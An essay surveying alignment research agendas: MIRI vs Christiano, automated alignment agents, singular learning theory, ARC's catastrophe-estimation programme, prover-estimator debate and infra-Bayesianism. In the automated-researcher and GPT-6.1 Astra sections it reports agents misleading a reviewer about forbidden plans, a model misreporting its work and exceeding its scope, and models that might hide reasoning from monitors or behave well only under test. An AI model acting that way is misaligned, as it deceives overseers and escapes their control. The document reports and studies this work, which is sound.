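The last doubt was that Dewey thought another approach looked better. He favoured training systems to reason in ways that match human examples or that people approve of, an idea largely from Christiano. If people would endorse each step of a system's reasoning, a very harmful decision would have to come from a series of endorsed steps. Such a system also wouldn't need to understand people perfectly. Christiano had pointed out that even a vague understanding is enough to know that people don't want to be killed, and a system that is roughly right about their wishes will ask before doing anything drastic.

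Dewey estimated a 20% chance that highly reliable agent design, if it matured, would significantly help people build aligned AI if they did little other alignment research, and a 10% chance once he allowed for that other research. Both figures assume that the theory matures, so the overall chance of it helping was lower. He still thought that even a 10% chance justified some support because so few people worked on it, and that MIRI was about the right size.

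Nate Soares replied for MIRI that AIXI was a poor test case because it combined ideas the field already used, such as searching a tree of possible actions, and so added little. He thought his usual precedents, such as Shannon and Turing, were a better guide. He compared early design mistakes to the 1970s decision to have the C programming language mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, which still causes security holes.

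Soares also thought that a serious flaw was less likely to lead straight to catastrophe than to produce a system that didn't work, or one that was misaligned in a way its developers could easily see. The danger was that they would then be unable to fix it in a reasonable time. This position is more moderate than the one Dewey assessed, and it gives experiments a larger role, since a developer who can see that a system is misaligned has presumably tested it.

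### Can anyone align a messy system?

These arguments stem from a disagreement about whether people can align a system whose reasoning they didn't design. Taylor described it in 2017 as a dispute over "messy" AI, which a training process finds by trial and adjustment, and "principled" AI, which follows a theory such as Bayesian probability. Christiano and the MIRI researchers did agree that a capable system could have almost any goal, that it would tend to gather resources and deceive its operators by default, and that patching individual failures wouldn't remove the cause.

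Taylor attributed to MIRI the idea that something can look messy just because nobody has discovered the principle behind it. If a neural network learns to predict which mathematical statements are true, it evidently handles uncertainty about mathematics somehow, but its developers have learned nothing about how to do so. A person can follow the reasoning of a planning program like Shannon's and see why it chose a move. MIRI thought that without a comparable explanation, it would be odd to feel confident that a system is aligned.

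If good reasoning is as messy as Christiano suspected, a principled system would struggle to compete with a messy one, and people would build the messy one. He therefore wanted a general recipe for using whatever methods produce a powerful AI to produce an aligned one that is nearly as efficient. Part of his plan was to check a small share of the AI's decisions thoroughly. People, with help from other AI systems, might spend a day judging a choice the AI made in a second. For each obstacle, he would look for a solution or a proof that none exists, since he had found that most technical problems have one or the other.

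A lot then depends on how much extra work the recipe requires. Christiano hoped that this work would grow more slowly than the AI project. If it grew with the square root of the project's size, a project of 100 units would need 10 units of alignment work, or 10%, and a project of 10,000 units would need 100, or 1%. If it stayed at a fixed share, careless developers would keep their advantage at every size. Wei Dai expected aligned systems to need more resources for many messy reasons and doubted that anyone would find a clean proof either way. Christiano conceded that at least one case he had studied, an AI that optimises translations against its own model of human judgement, might defeat his most ambitious goal.

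Taylor remained somewhat optimistic about Christiano's approach. She thought that if it failed, it would probably be because he wanted to align any AI that someone might build, which is much harder than finding one good design. But she saw a problem that both sides needed to solve. Training suits what she called "learning problems", tasks where people can score the AI's answer with less than about two weeks of work. Advanced AI will also face questions that nobody can score with so little work, and it needs ways of reasoning that remain reliable on them. Christiano mostly agreed that this called for foundational research, so the two programmes were less opposed than their supporters sometimes suggested.

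### Drexler's objection, and research that changes what people build

Both sides mostly pictured one AI with goals of its own. In 2019 Eric Drexler argued that alignment theorists had borrowed this abstraction from economists' models of human choice, which describe a person as a single agent with stable preferences. He observed that AI developers mostly build systems for particular tasks. They could reach very broad capabilities by combining many such systems, including some that help develop new AI, without building one agent that pursues long-term goals.

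Developers have since built agents on purpose, because a system that can finish a long job alone is worth more than one that needs constant instructions. Drexler's argument therefore doesn't rule out goal-directed AI, but it does show that assuming "only" a goal-directed agent is a bigger assumption than it seems, because it depends on how companies will organise their systems.

Alignment researchers may also be able to influence how future AI is designed, because developers choose a design partly according to what they know how to control. If good alignment methods exist for language models and not for some rival design, a careful company has a reason to keep using language models. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training a system on people's choices between pairs of its behaviours, and companies later used it to turn language models into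 chat assistants. The method spread partly because it made the products better. A safety method that only adds cost would have much less influence on what companies build.

### What automated researchers have achieved

Dewey complained that complete axiomatic theories had never fixed a problem in a real system. Work on today's models can now meet that standard, at least for problems that someone can measure. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested whether AI agents could find the fixes themselves. The tests covered ten failures with public benchmarks, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief), obeying disguised harmful requests, and reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success).

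For each failure, five agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open model. Each agent read a literature survey, proposed a method and wrote it up before seeing any results. It then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor and sent it to a separate program for scoring. The agents shared their results on a forum. They were not allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger model or use benchmark data, and another AI read their code to enforce this.

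Chen and colleagues measured how much of the distance to a perfect score a method closed on each benchmark $b$:

$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}$$

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.9 has closed three quarters of the gap. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the fractions of the gap closed, which falls below the ordinary average when results are uneven. For example, fractions of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an average of 0.63 but a geometric mean of 0.43. If any benchmark was at or below its starting level, the whole score was zero. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

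Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. For all ten failures, the leading method also helped on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times as large, and mostly held in tests with Petri, a tool that simulates difficult conversations to draw out bad behaviour. When agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise.

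The comparison with people needs more care. Chen and colleagues asked 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety for ideas on seven of the failures, and gave them up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' figure was the highest of about 150 noisy scores. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and people closed 20%, but the human figure is an average of six proposals. The agents' advantage over the best human proposal was much smaller (20%).

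Most of the agents' methods refined published ones. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and for power seeking, 95% used a standard way of training on preferences. This supports Christiano's view that people can make progress without a new theory of intelligence. It gives less support to his hope that the methods will work on much more capable systems, because the models in the main experiment were far less capable than the agents fixing them.

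Chen and colleagues therefore tried the reverse. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, before most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found roughly 2,400 training examples that raised the model's alignment score to 65%, against 72% for the version Anthropic released. That is impressive for so little data, but the two models were close in ability, scoring 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability. Sonnet 5 also optimised the Petri score directly, so Petri was no longer the independent check it had been for the small models.

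All ten failures were learning problems in Taylor's sense, because a benchmark could score each attempt within hours. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. The word "well-characterized" in the paper's title reflects this limit, but the version on Anthropic's blog leaves it out and is titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The limit matters because, as *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) explains, even automated researchers that aren't sabotaging anything could produce convincing work with critical errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers would then be confident in a system that is not aligned.

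An earlier experiment by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, comes closer to the hard case. Their agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and did better than human researchers. But showing that they did better required some way of scoring the results.

In the August study, a monitor found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 cases the agent resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported as results came from these attempts. Anthropic thinks the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its written reasoning, but warns that later models may not. By Taylor's 2016 standard, this safeguard is unsatisfactory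 in the long term because it depends on the system not thinking to hide its reasoning.

### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

Chen and colleagues did not test whether their improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. In September 2026 OpenAI showed that alignment can get worse from one version of a model to the next. It had described GPT-6 Astra as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and better at staying within its authorised scope. The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, was worse at staying within scope.

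OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model designed to do more complex work with less human help, after internal tests raised safety concerns. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. OpenAI had reason to take these results seriously, because hundreds of its agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test that summer.

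Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that in the new version, OpenAI had fixed an earlier problem with laziness. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that anything to do with safety and alignment involves a trade-off. Training the model to persist with difficult work may also have made it less willing to stop and ask, but this is a guess that tests of behaviour alone can't confirm.

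This was close to what Soares predicted in 2017, a misaligned system whose developers can easily see the problem. It also counts somewhat against the idea that a rough understanding of people is enough, because GPT-6.1 Astra presumably could have explained that users want accurate reports of its work, but it didn't always give them.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI kept the underlying model for further reinforcement learning and released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later. This suggests the company could correct the problem well enough to meet its own standard, though a decision to release is weaker evidence than a published test. OpenAI had also paused training of its most capable systems after a series of security incidents, and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. Cutting off access limits the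 damage a model can do but doesn't change what it tries to do.

Good results on one model don't remove the need to test its successor, even within the same family. Testing caught the problem here because GPT-6.1 Astra misbehaved while OpenAI was watching. A model that recognised the tests and stayed within its scope until release would have passed them.

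## The case for assuming a trained neural network but no particular model

GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra behaved differently, but both were neural networks that OpenAI trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors on the training data. Some alignment researchers think a theory should assume only that future AI will be a neural network trained this way. They call the study of trained networks in general the science of deep learning, and since at least 2023 they have recommended it as an alternative to agent foundations.

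Proponents of this assumption start from the trade-off between robustness and tractability. They think "some kind of agent" assumes too little and "something like today's chatbots" too much. They also make the bolder claim that a trained network may be the safest assumption available. Researchers still argue about whether capable systems will behave like expected utility maximisers, whereas the strongest AI systems have been neural networks for years.

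The assumption also lets researchers study how training gives a system its goals. UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, points out that training examples determine a network's behaviour only on a narrow range of inputs. Infinitely many functions match those examples but differ on other inputs. Which one the network learns depends on its inductive biases, the tendencies to learn some functions rather than others that come from its architecture, training algorithm and so on. If very few possible goals are safe, there is a strong reason to study these biases, because we can't expect training to produce a safe goal without knowing which goals it tends to produce.

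Even small networks can learn different methods for the same task. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) describes networks that learned the multiplication tables of finite groups, which generalise ordinary arithmetic. Each network's method used a few mathematical components, but networks with different random starting weights used different ones. Two networks with equally low training error can therefore behave differently on unfamiliar inputs.

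Some regularities may also hold for networks of every size. Researchers in Max Tegmark's group found evidence that networks learn many separate skills, roughly in order of usefulness. If that is generally true, it counts against the sharp left turn that Soares feared. A small, simple core of general intelligence would be useful and quick to learn, so a network should pick it up early in training rather than suddenly at the end. Other researchers dispute such findings, but experiments can settle the question.

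One critic objected that human values have to survive two changes: a trained transformer replaces humans as the smartest thing alive, and is then replaced by a system it designed. That system could be a hand-written program that searches through plans, or a network that learns by the same rule as the human brain, and findings about gradient descent might not apply to either. The critic thought that halting AI progress before the second change would be as hard as halting it now.

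Supporters could reply, in line with Christiano's less demanding idea of success, that if the first very capable networks are aligned, they can work on aligning their successors. The science of deep learning would then have to work only once, but on systems that people will trust with the rest of the problem. Supporters also concede that this science can't determine which goals an AI should have.

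### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe has developed for more than two decades, is a mathematical account of which solution a learner finds. It describes an ideal Bayesian learner that starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights. The learner then raises or lowers each probability according to how well that setting predicts the data, and the updated probabilities form the posterior.

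A solution gets more of the posterior if many nearby settings of the weights work almost as well. Suppose a model has two weights, $a$ and $b$, each between −1 and 1, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. If the loss is $a^2 + b^2$, only one setting is perfect, and a random setting has about a 0.008% chance of a loss below 0.0001. In Levine's example, the loss is $a^2b^2$, so every setting with $a = 0$ or $b = 0$ is perfect, and the chance is about 5.6%, roughly 700 times as high.

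The share of settings with loss below $\varepsilon$ shrinks roughly like $\varepsilon^\lambda$ as $\varepsilon$ gets smaller. The exponent $\lambda$ is called the learning coefficient, and a smaller $\lambda$ means that low-loss settings are more common. It is 1 for the loss $a^2 + b^2$ and ½ for $a^2b^2$. In real networks, many changes to the weights leave the loss unchanged. For instance, if the weights leading out of a unit are all zero, the weights leading into it can take any value without changing what the network does.

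The theory ranks solutions by their free energy, and the posterior favours whichever solution has less. For a solution with loss $L$ per example, after $n$ examples, the free energy is approximately

$$F_n \approx nL + \lambda \log n$$

Here $L$ is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the data. The second term is a penalty for complexity. With $n$ examples, a learner can only distinguish solutions whose losses differ by more than about $1/n$. The share of parameter settings whose loss is within $1/n$ of the lowest is about $(1/n)^\lambda$, and the negative logarithm of that share is $\lambda \log n$.

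Suppose a simple solution has a learning coefficient of 10 and a complex one has 50, but the simple solution's loss is 0.01 higher per example. The simple solution pays $0.01n$ for its worse predictions and saves $40 \log n$ on complexity:

| Examples | Cost of the higher loss | Saving on complexity | Preferred solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 368 | simple |
| 43,000 | 430 | 427 | about equal |
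| 100,000 | 1,000 | 461 | complex |

The learner prefers the simple, worse solution until it has seen about 43,000 examples. The switch is then abrupt, because the odds between two solutions depend exponentially on the difference in free energy. A thousand examples before the crossing, the odds are more than 8,000 to 1 for the simple solution, and a thousand after it they are more than 8,000 to 1 against. (This ignores smaller terms in the formula and assumes that the gap in the data is exactly 0.01.)

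If two solutions have equal loss, only their complexity determines which is favored. With a million examples, a difference of 1 in the learning coefficient, which measures complexity, gives odds of a million to one in favor of the simpler solution. *Patterning* (2026) calls this internal model selection.

None of this means that training favors aligned solutions, since the simple solution could easily be the wrong one. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) extended the theory to reinforcement learning and trained an agent to find cheese in a grid. In about a third of the episodes the cheese was in the top-left corner, and in the others it could be anywhere. The agent first moved up or left with equal probability. It then headed for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if it could, and only later went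 straight to the cheese. At each change, the agent came much closer to the reward of the best possible policy, and its estimated learning coefficient rose, as the theory had predicted.

Anyone who tested the agent with the cheese in the corner during the middle stage would have thought it was looking for cheese. If the theory held for large systems, developers could use it to plan how to get past such a stage. In the numerical example, adding training data that doubles the loss gap to 0.02 moves the crossing from 43,000 examples to about 20,000.

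### How far real training departs from the theory

Developers train large networks by stochastic gradient descent, which starts from random weights and follows the slope of the loss on small batches of data, rather than by calculating a posterior. Levine says that the theory is exact for Bayesian learning, but that whether it predicts what gradient descent finds is a central open question.

Bayesian learning and gradient descent differ in ways that could matter a lot. A Bayesian learner compares every solution at once, including ones that gradient descent would never reach from where it started. The theory also describes a learner that keeps receiving data, whereas stochastic gradient descent is usually a local search on a fixed sample, as *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) notes. So a developer can't use the figure of 43,000 examples to predict the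 training step at which the network will switch.

Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, found a closer connection late in training. They modelled a network's weights as a fluid diffusing through porous rock. They found that, with reasonable training settings, the weights settle into approximately a tempered posterior, one that gives the data more or less influence than Bayes' rule would, with a correction for the places training can't reach. They also report experimental support. But the result describes how the weights spread out within a region, and what matters for alignment may be which region training enters.

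Elliott and colleagues say that experiments have confirmed the theory for Bayesian learning in small models, but they call its link to gradient descent in systems such as transformers conjectural. Their own agent operated in a very small grid. *You Are What You Eat* (2025), which argues that alignment needs this kind of theory, concedes that gradient descent doesn't necessarily find the most probable weights. It makes the more modest claim that the theory is a useful guide to how structure develops inside networks.

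UK AISI lists many standard engineering practices that still lack a good explanation, including momentum, batch sizes and normalisation. It wants either a theory of them or reasonable assurance that they don't matter. It also asks whether researchers could use learning coefficients, which they can estimate by sampling, to predict when a model will become more or less honest. For now, the theory gives alignment researchers something to measure and a plausible hypothesis about it, but they don't yet know whether the measurement would reveal a deceptive model.

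### The matching sampling principle

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Christiano founded, is looking for a method that doesn't depend on which solutions training tends to find. The method would use a network's trained weights and an explanation of their structure to estimate how often the network will do something catastrophic.

Ordinary testing is bad at estimating the chance of a catastrophe when catastrophes are rare. In *Low probability estimation*, ARC's Jacob Hilton imagines a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. ARC's *Competing with sampling* explains how knowing a model's structure could help. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The chance of catastrophe is $10^{-18}$, so testers would need about $10^{18}$ random inputs to see one. Estimating the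 three probabilities separately and multiplying them takes only about three million inputs. This shortcut depends on the conditions being independent. If one hidden trigger sets off all three, the true chance is one in a million, which is a trillion times the estimate.

A single artificial neuron is simple enough to work out exactly. A ReLU unit multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the results, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero if it isn't. Suppose the inputs are independent draws from a standard bell curve and the weights have norm 2, meaning that their squares add up to 4. The total then follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and the average output is

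$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ReLU}(w \cdot x)] = \frac{\lVert w \rVert}{\sqrt{2\pi}} = \frac{2}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.798$$

We can calculate this mean from the weights without running the unit. The outputs have variance $2 - 0.798^2 \approx 1.363$, so estimating the mean by sampling with a standard error of 0.01 would require $1.363 / 0.01^2$, or about 13,600 draws.

ARC conjectures that something like this is possible for every network. Its matching sampling principle is that for any architecture $M$, there is an estimator $\mathbb{G}$ that does at least as well as sampling by reasoning from the network's structure. The estimator gets the weights $\theta$, an explanation $\pi$ that is at most roughly as long as the weights, and a tolerance $\varepsilon$. It can take about as long as running the network on $1/\varepsilon^2$ inputs, and its error can't exceed the average error of sampling with that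 many runs:

$$\left(\mathbb{G}(\theta, \pi, \varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}[M_\theta(x)]\right)^2 \le \varepsilon^2\, \text{Var}[M_\theta(x)]$$

This version has a loophole, because the explanation could contain the answer. A short explanation can't list the answers to every question, so ARC's final version gives the estimator a randomly chosen question about the network and requires it to be accurate on average over all such questions.

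The estimator also has to be "mechanistic", a term ARC can't yet define. Informally, it must never extrapolate from behaviour it has examined to behaviour it hasn't. Suppose a network takes 20-bit inputs, its known structure suggests an average output of 0, and it outputs 1 on all 100 inputs that someone tries. Sampling gives an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator changes its estimate only for the 100 inputs it checked, out of 1,048,576, and gives an average of about 0.0001. If the network does always output 1, there should be a reason, and the explanation has to include it. This restriction makes sense for a network that might behave well only when it recognises a test, though it would be unreasonable for most machines.

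### From random networks to trained ones

The best result so far is for untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks that alternate between multiplying by a matrix of weights and applying a function such as ReLU. The shortcut for one unit fails after the first layer because the outputs no longer follow a bell curve. Wu and colleagues therefore track cumulants, which are numbers that summarise a distribution. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order ones are variances and covariances, and higher-order ones measure how far the distribution is from a bell curve. The algorithm estimates each layer's cumulants from the previous layer's until it reaches the average output.

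The proof covers networks with random weights, a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions in place of ReLU. For a small enough error $\varepsilon$, the best algorithm takes time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$, where $n$ is the number of units in each layer, while sampling takes time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$. In experiments with ReLU networks 256 units wide, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once they tracked fourth-order cumulants, though the theory implies that they would do better than sampling again in a wide enough network.

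The method did especially well on rare events. With about as much computation as testing 5,695 samples takes, it estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 to within 30%. Testing that many samples would probably not produce even one such event.

Still, a network with random weights has no learned behaviour that could be hidden. Hilton's team had earlier tried methods that examine the internals of small language models, transformers with one to four layers. These methods beat simple sampling but did worse than more sophisticated black-box methods. Wu and colleagues expect that estimating the behaviour of trained networks will probably require access to the training process.

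Most cryptographers believe any program can be scrambled so that an efficient observer learns nothing from its code except how it responds to inputs. If a network's weights could be scrambled like that, studying them after training might be hopeless. ARC therefore wants a second program to monitor training and extend an explanation of the network as each new structure appears. ARC conjectures that this program would need at most about as much time as training itself. Doubling the cost of an AI system would be worthwhile if it prevented a catastrophe, but the method wouldn't help with a model trained without this monitoring.

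ARC also states the principle for any computer program with a time limit, which assumes even less than a neural network. Its version for training covers any procedure that selects a network's parameters. In theory, then, the principle covers the hand-written planner that a transformer might design, the kind of case that worried the critic of the science of deep learning. In practice, ARC has mostly developed estimators for one kind of problem at a time. In *Competing with sampling*, it had no solution for random recurrent networks, which reuse the same weights at every step, and expected them to be much harder than MLPs.

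In 2026 ARC published an overview of the programme by one of its researchers. The plan is to train a network until its estimated chance of catastrophe is acceptably low. But the researcher acknowledges that ARC doesn't fully understand any non-trivial example of turning a network's structure into advice for the estimator, and says that continued failure to find good toy examples would be "a huge red flag".

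Another gap is how to handle real data. The inputs that matter are what people will ask a future chatbot, and these don't follow a bell curve. ARC is willing to learn about them from samples because the world, unlike a network, hasn't been through training that could have shaped it to fool people. This distinction is sensible, apart from the risk of someone tampering with the data, but ARC has spent very little time on the details.

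The plan also needs a mathematical definition of good behaviour, which the author considers its most neglected part. An estimator might correctly predict that the cameras will show smiling people without revealing that the AI has hacked the cameras. ARC hopes to catch such cases by detecting when a network gets a good score for the wrong reasons, but the author says nobody has stated this as a precise conjecture. The programme so far has a strong theorem about random networks but mostly conjectures about the trained networks that could be dangerous.

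### Debate

Debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, does not use a network's internals. Two AI systems argue about an answer that is too hard for a person to check. Suppose one system writes a large piece of software and the other claims that a particular function is wrong. They argue about smaller and smaller parts of the code until they disagree only about which version of a library is installed. A person can check that without understanding the rest of the code.

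The theory of debate assumes that training finds winning strategies. If the rules make honesty the winning strategy, a well-trained debater will be honest, whatever its architecture. Such rules are hard to find when the debaters, like the judge, have limited computing power.

A dishonest debater can exploit that limit with an obfuscated argument. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime, when it is actually the product of two large primes. She divides the possible smaller factors into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Bob can quickly show that the number isn't prime, with a test that doesn't find its factors. Both debaters therefore know that Alice's argument has a flaw, but neither can tell which of the ten claims is false, because that would require factoring the number.

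*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that Bob doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, only gives a probability for each. Alice then picks a subclaim to continue with and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. If she is right about the direction, she earns a reward proportional to the size of his error.

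In the prime number example, Bob gives each of the ten subclaims a 10% chance of being false. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she divides that range into ten and tries again, his error falls to about 0.01. Alice can't gain much, because she doesn't know where the flaw is either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that Bob can do something similar against any dishonest strategy without using much more computation than Alice.

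An honest Alice can win only if she can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is stable. An argument is stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an $\epsilon$ chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a $\rho\epsilon$ chance of being wrong, for some small number $\rho$. For example, if two thirds of studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies support it is stable with $\rho = 4$. A proof that needs all ten of its steps has $\rho = 10$, because if it contains one error that is equally likely to be in any step, each step has only a 10% chance of being wrong but the proof is certain to fail.

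Alice can lose with a correct argument if it is unstable. This makes debate less useful but not less safe, since Bob can still defeat false arguments. The original preprint defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version contains the corrected proof.

The number of subclaims also has to stay small, because the bound on Bob's computation contains a factor of $2^{3q}$ for $q$ subclaims. The factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten.

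If these conditions hold on nearly every question, Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that Alice answers correctly with probability above $1 - 5\epsilon$ once training reaches equilibrium. At this equilibrium, Alice can't do noticeably better given how Bob will respond, and Bob responds almost as well as possible. For the theorem to guarantee 95% accuracy with $\rho = 4$ and five levels of subclaims, each condition can fail on only about one question in 410,000. Training also has to bring each player within a similarly small margin of its best possible payoff, on a scale from −1 to 1.

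The proof shows that a good enough Bob exists, but doesn't show that training will find him. It constructs him using a procedure that requires the correct answers, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues say nobody could run that procedure. They suggest that developers could tell from Alice's average payoff whether training had succeeded. But a high payoff could also mean that Bob is a weak opponent, so developers would need separate evidence that he is close to his best. The theorem also assumes that the human judge's final answers are correct, and protecting debate against systematic human errors remains an open problem.

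Even at equilibrium, the guarantee holds only on average. UK AISI points out that in high-stakes settings a single error could cause large-scale harm, and the remaining 5% could include the questions that matter most. It also asks whether learning theory could detect that a debater is stuck at a local minimum, where no small change to its weights would improve it even though a much better strategy exists. Detecting this would require a theory of gradient descent itself, which singular learning theory doesn't yet provide.

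## The case for designing the system to fit the theory

The debate theorem proves that a good enough opponent for Alice exists, but not that training will find one. Developers could avoid having to predict what training will produce by choosing a design they can prove things about. Rice and Manheim called this precise specification.

Vanessa Kosoy has developed this idea further than most in her learning-theoretic agenda. She starts from AIXI, the ideal agent that weighs every computable world, and tries to repair its defects until the theory describes an agent that could run.

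### Starting from what a safe learner must achieve

In *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes compares Kosoy's method with his own. Like most people who work on neural networks, he starts with an algorithm that might become very capable and asks how to make it safe. Kosoy first writes down what a safe system would have to achieve, precisely enough to prove theorems about it. She then looks for algorithms that provably achieve it.

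The requirement is usually a limit on regret, which is how far a system's score falls below the best possible score in the world it is actually in. For a policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$ over $T$ steps,

$$\text{Reg}_T(\pi, \nu) = \max_{\pi'} V^{\pi'}_{\nu,T} - V^{\pi}_{\nu,T}$$

where $V$ is the expected total reward. A regret bound keeps this difference below some limit in every environment on a list. Suppose the limit is $10\sqrt{T}$ points. The learner could lose 100 points in its first 100 steps, or one per step, but no more than 10,000 in its first million, or 0.01 per step. AIXI's definition promises only a good average across possible worlds, which is little comfort to people who live in one of them.

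A high score shows that an AI is safe only if the score measures the right thing. If it does, a single proof that the AI scores well could rule out many kinds of bad behaviour. For example, if disabling its own off-switch would give the AI a bad score, a proof that it scores well also shows that it won't do this, so nobody has to study off-switches separately.

Such proofs are difficult for the real world because some mistakes are permanent. Suppose a learner has to press one of two buttons. In one possible world, button A earns a point per step forever and button B earns nothing. In another, the rewards are swapped. Whichever button the learner presses, it misses out on a point per step forever in one of the two worlds, so no algorithm can have low regret in both. Most published regret bounds assume that there are no such traps, or that the learner can start again.

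Kosoy's solution is to let the AI hand control to a human adviser. She assumes that the adviser avoids traps and at least sometimes takes the best action. The AI limits itself to actions that it is fairly confident the adviser might take, and asks for help less and less often. She proved a regret bound for this arrangement. Her assumption is plausible for routine work at a keyboard, but much less so if the AI is designing a reactor that the adviser doesn't understand.

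Even without traps, a simple world can take a very long time to learn. A 20-bit password is short, but a learner needs about half a million guesses on average to find it. Kosoy therefore wants a bound that treats guessing the password as luck and penalises the learner only for missing patterns it could have worked out.

### When the truth isn't on the list

A more basic problem is that the predictions of any learner that, like AIXI, starts with a list of hypotheses and adjusts their probabilities by Bayes' rule may never converge if the true hypothesis is missing from the list. When the true hypothesis is on the list, which learning theorists call the realizable case, the learner's predictions eventually match what happens.

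*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* illustrates this with a learner that assumes a coin has some fixed bias and that every bias is equally likely at first. After $h$ heads in $n$ flips, it puts the chance of another head at $(h+1)/(n+2)$. If the coin actually alternates between heads and tails, the estimate approaches one half, which is wrong but harmless. But suppose the flips come in runs that double in length: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. After the run of 64 heads, there have been 85 heads in 127 flips, and the learner puts the chance of another head at 67%. The next 128 flips are all tails. By the end of that run, it puts the chance of another tail at 67%, and 256 heads follow. More data never helps, because the learner's assumptions rule out any pattern in the flips.

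A designer could easily add that pattern to the agent's list of hypotheses, but not a full description of the world. An embedded agent would need a hypothesis describing a world that contains the agent itself and other agents that may be modelling it in return. Kosoy objects that a Bayesian agent is certain from the start that the world is simple enough for it to compute.

One reader objected that an agent can sometimes learn which hypothesis is true without being able to simulate any of them. Suppose it has to find out whether a machine reports the size of the largest group of points in a network that are all connected to one another, or the size of the largest group with no connections at all. Both numbers can be extremely hard to compute, but the agent can give the machine a network of 50 points in which every pair is connected and see whether it answers 50 or 1. The reply was that such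 cases are contrived, and that an exact description of the universe is unlikely to be on any list of hypotheses that someone could write down and an agent could learn from. That seems right, though it doesn't show how much harm an inexact description does.

### Infra-Bayesianism

Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism to deal with this. In ordinary Bayesian learning, a hypothesis assigns a probability to everything the agent might observe. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, so it can describe one part of the world and leave the rest open. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Kosoy gave the example of an endless string of bits in which every odd-numbered bit is zero. The hypothesis contains every distribution that fits this description, so it would still be true if the even-numbered bits followed a rule too complex for the agent to compute.

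The agent then chooses the policy with the best worst case over the set $C$ of distributions:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{P \in C} \mathbb{E}_P[U \mid \pi]$$

Suppose action X gives a reward of 10 if one model of the world is right and 0 if another is right, while action Y gives 4 either way. An agent that assigns each model a 50% probability expects 5 from X and chooses it. An infra-Bayesian agent considers a set of probabilities and chooses the action with the highest expected reward in the worst case. If the set includes every probability from 0% to 100%, X's worst case is 0, so the agent chooses Y. But if the set only allows the first model a probability between 45% and 70%, X's worst case is 4.5, so the agent chooses X.

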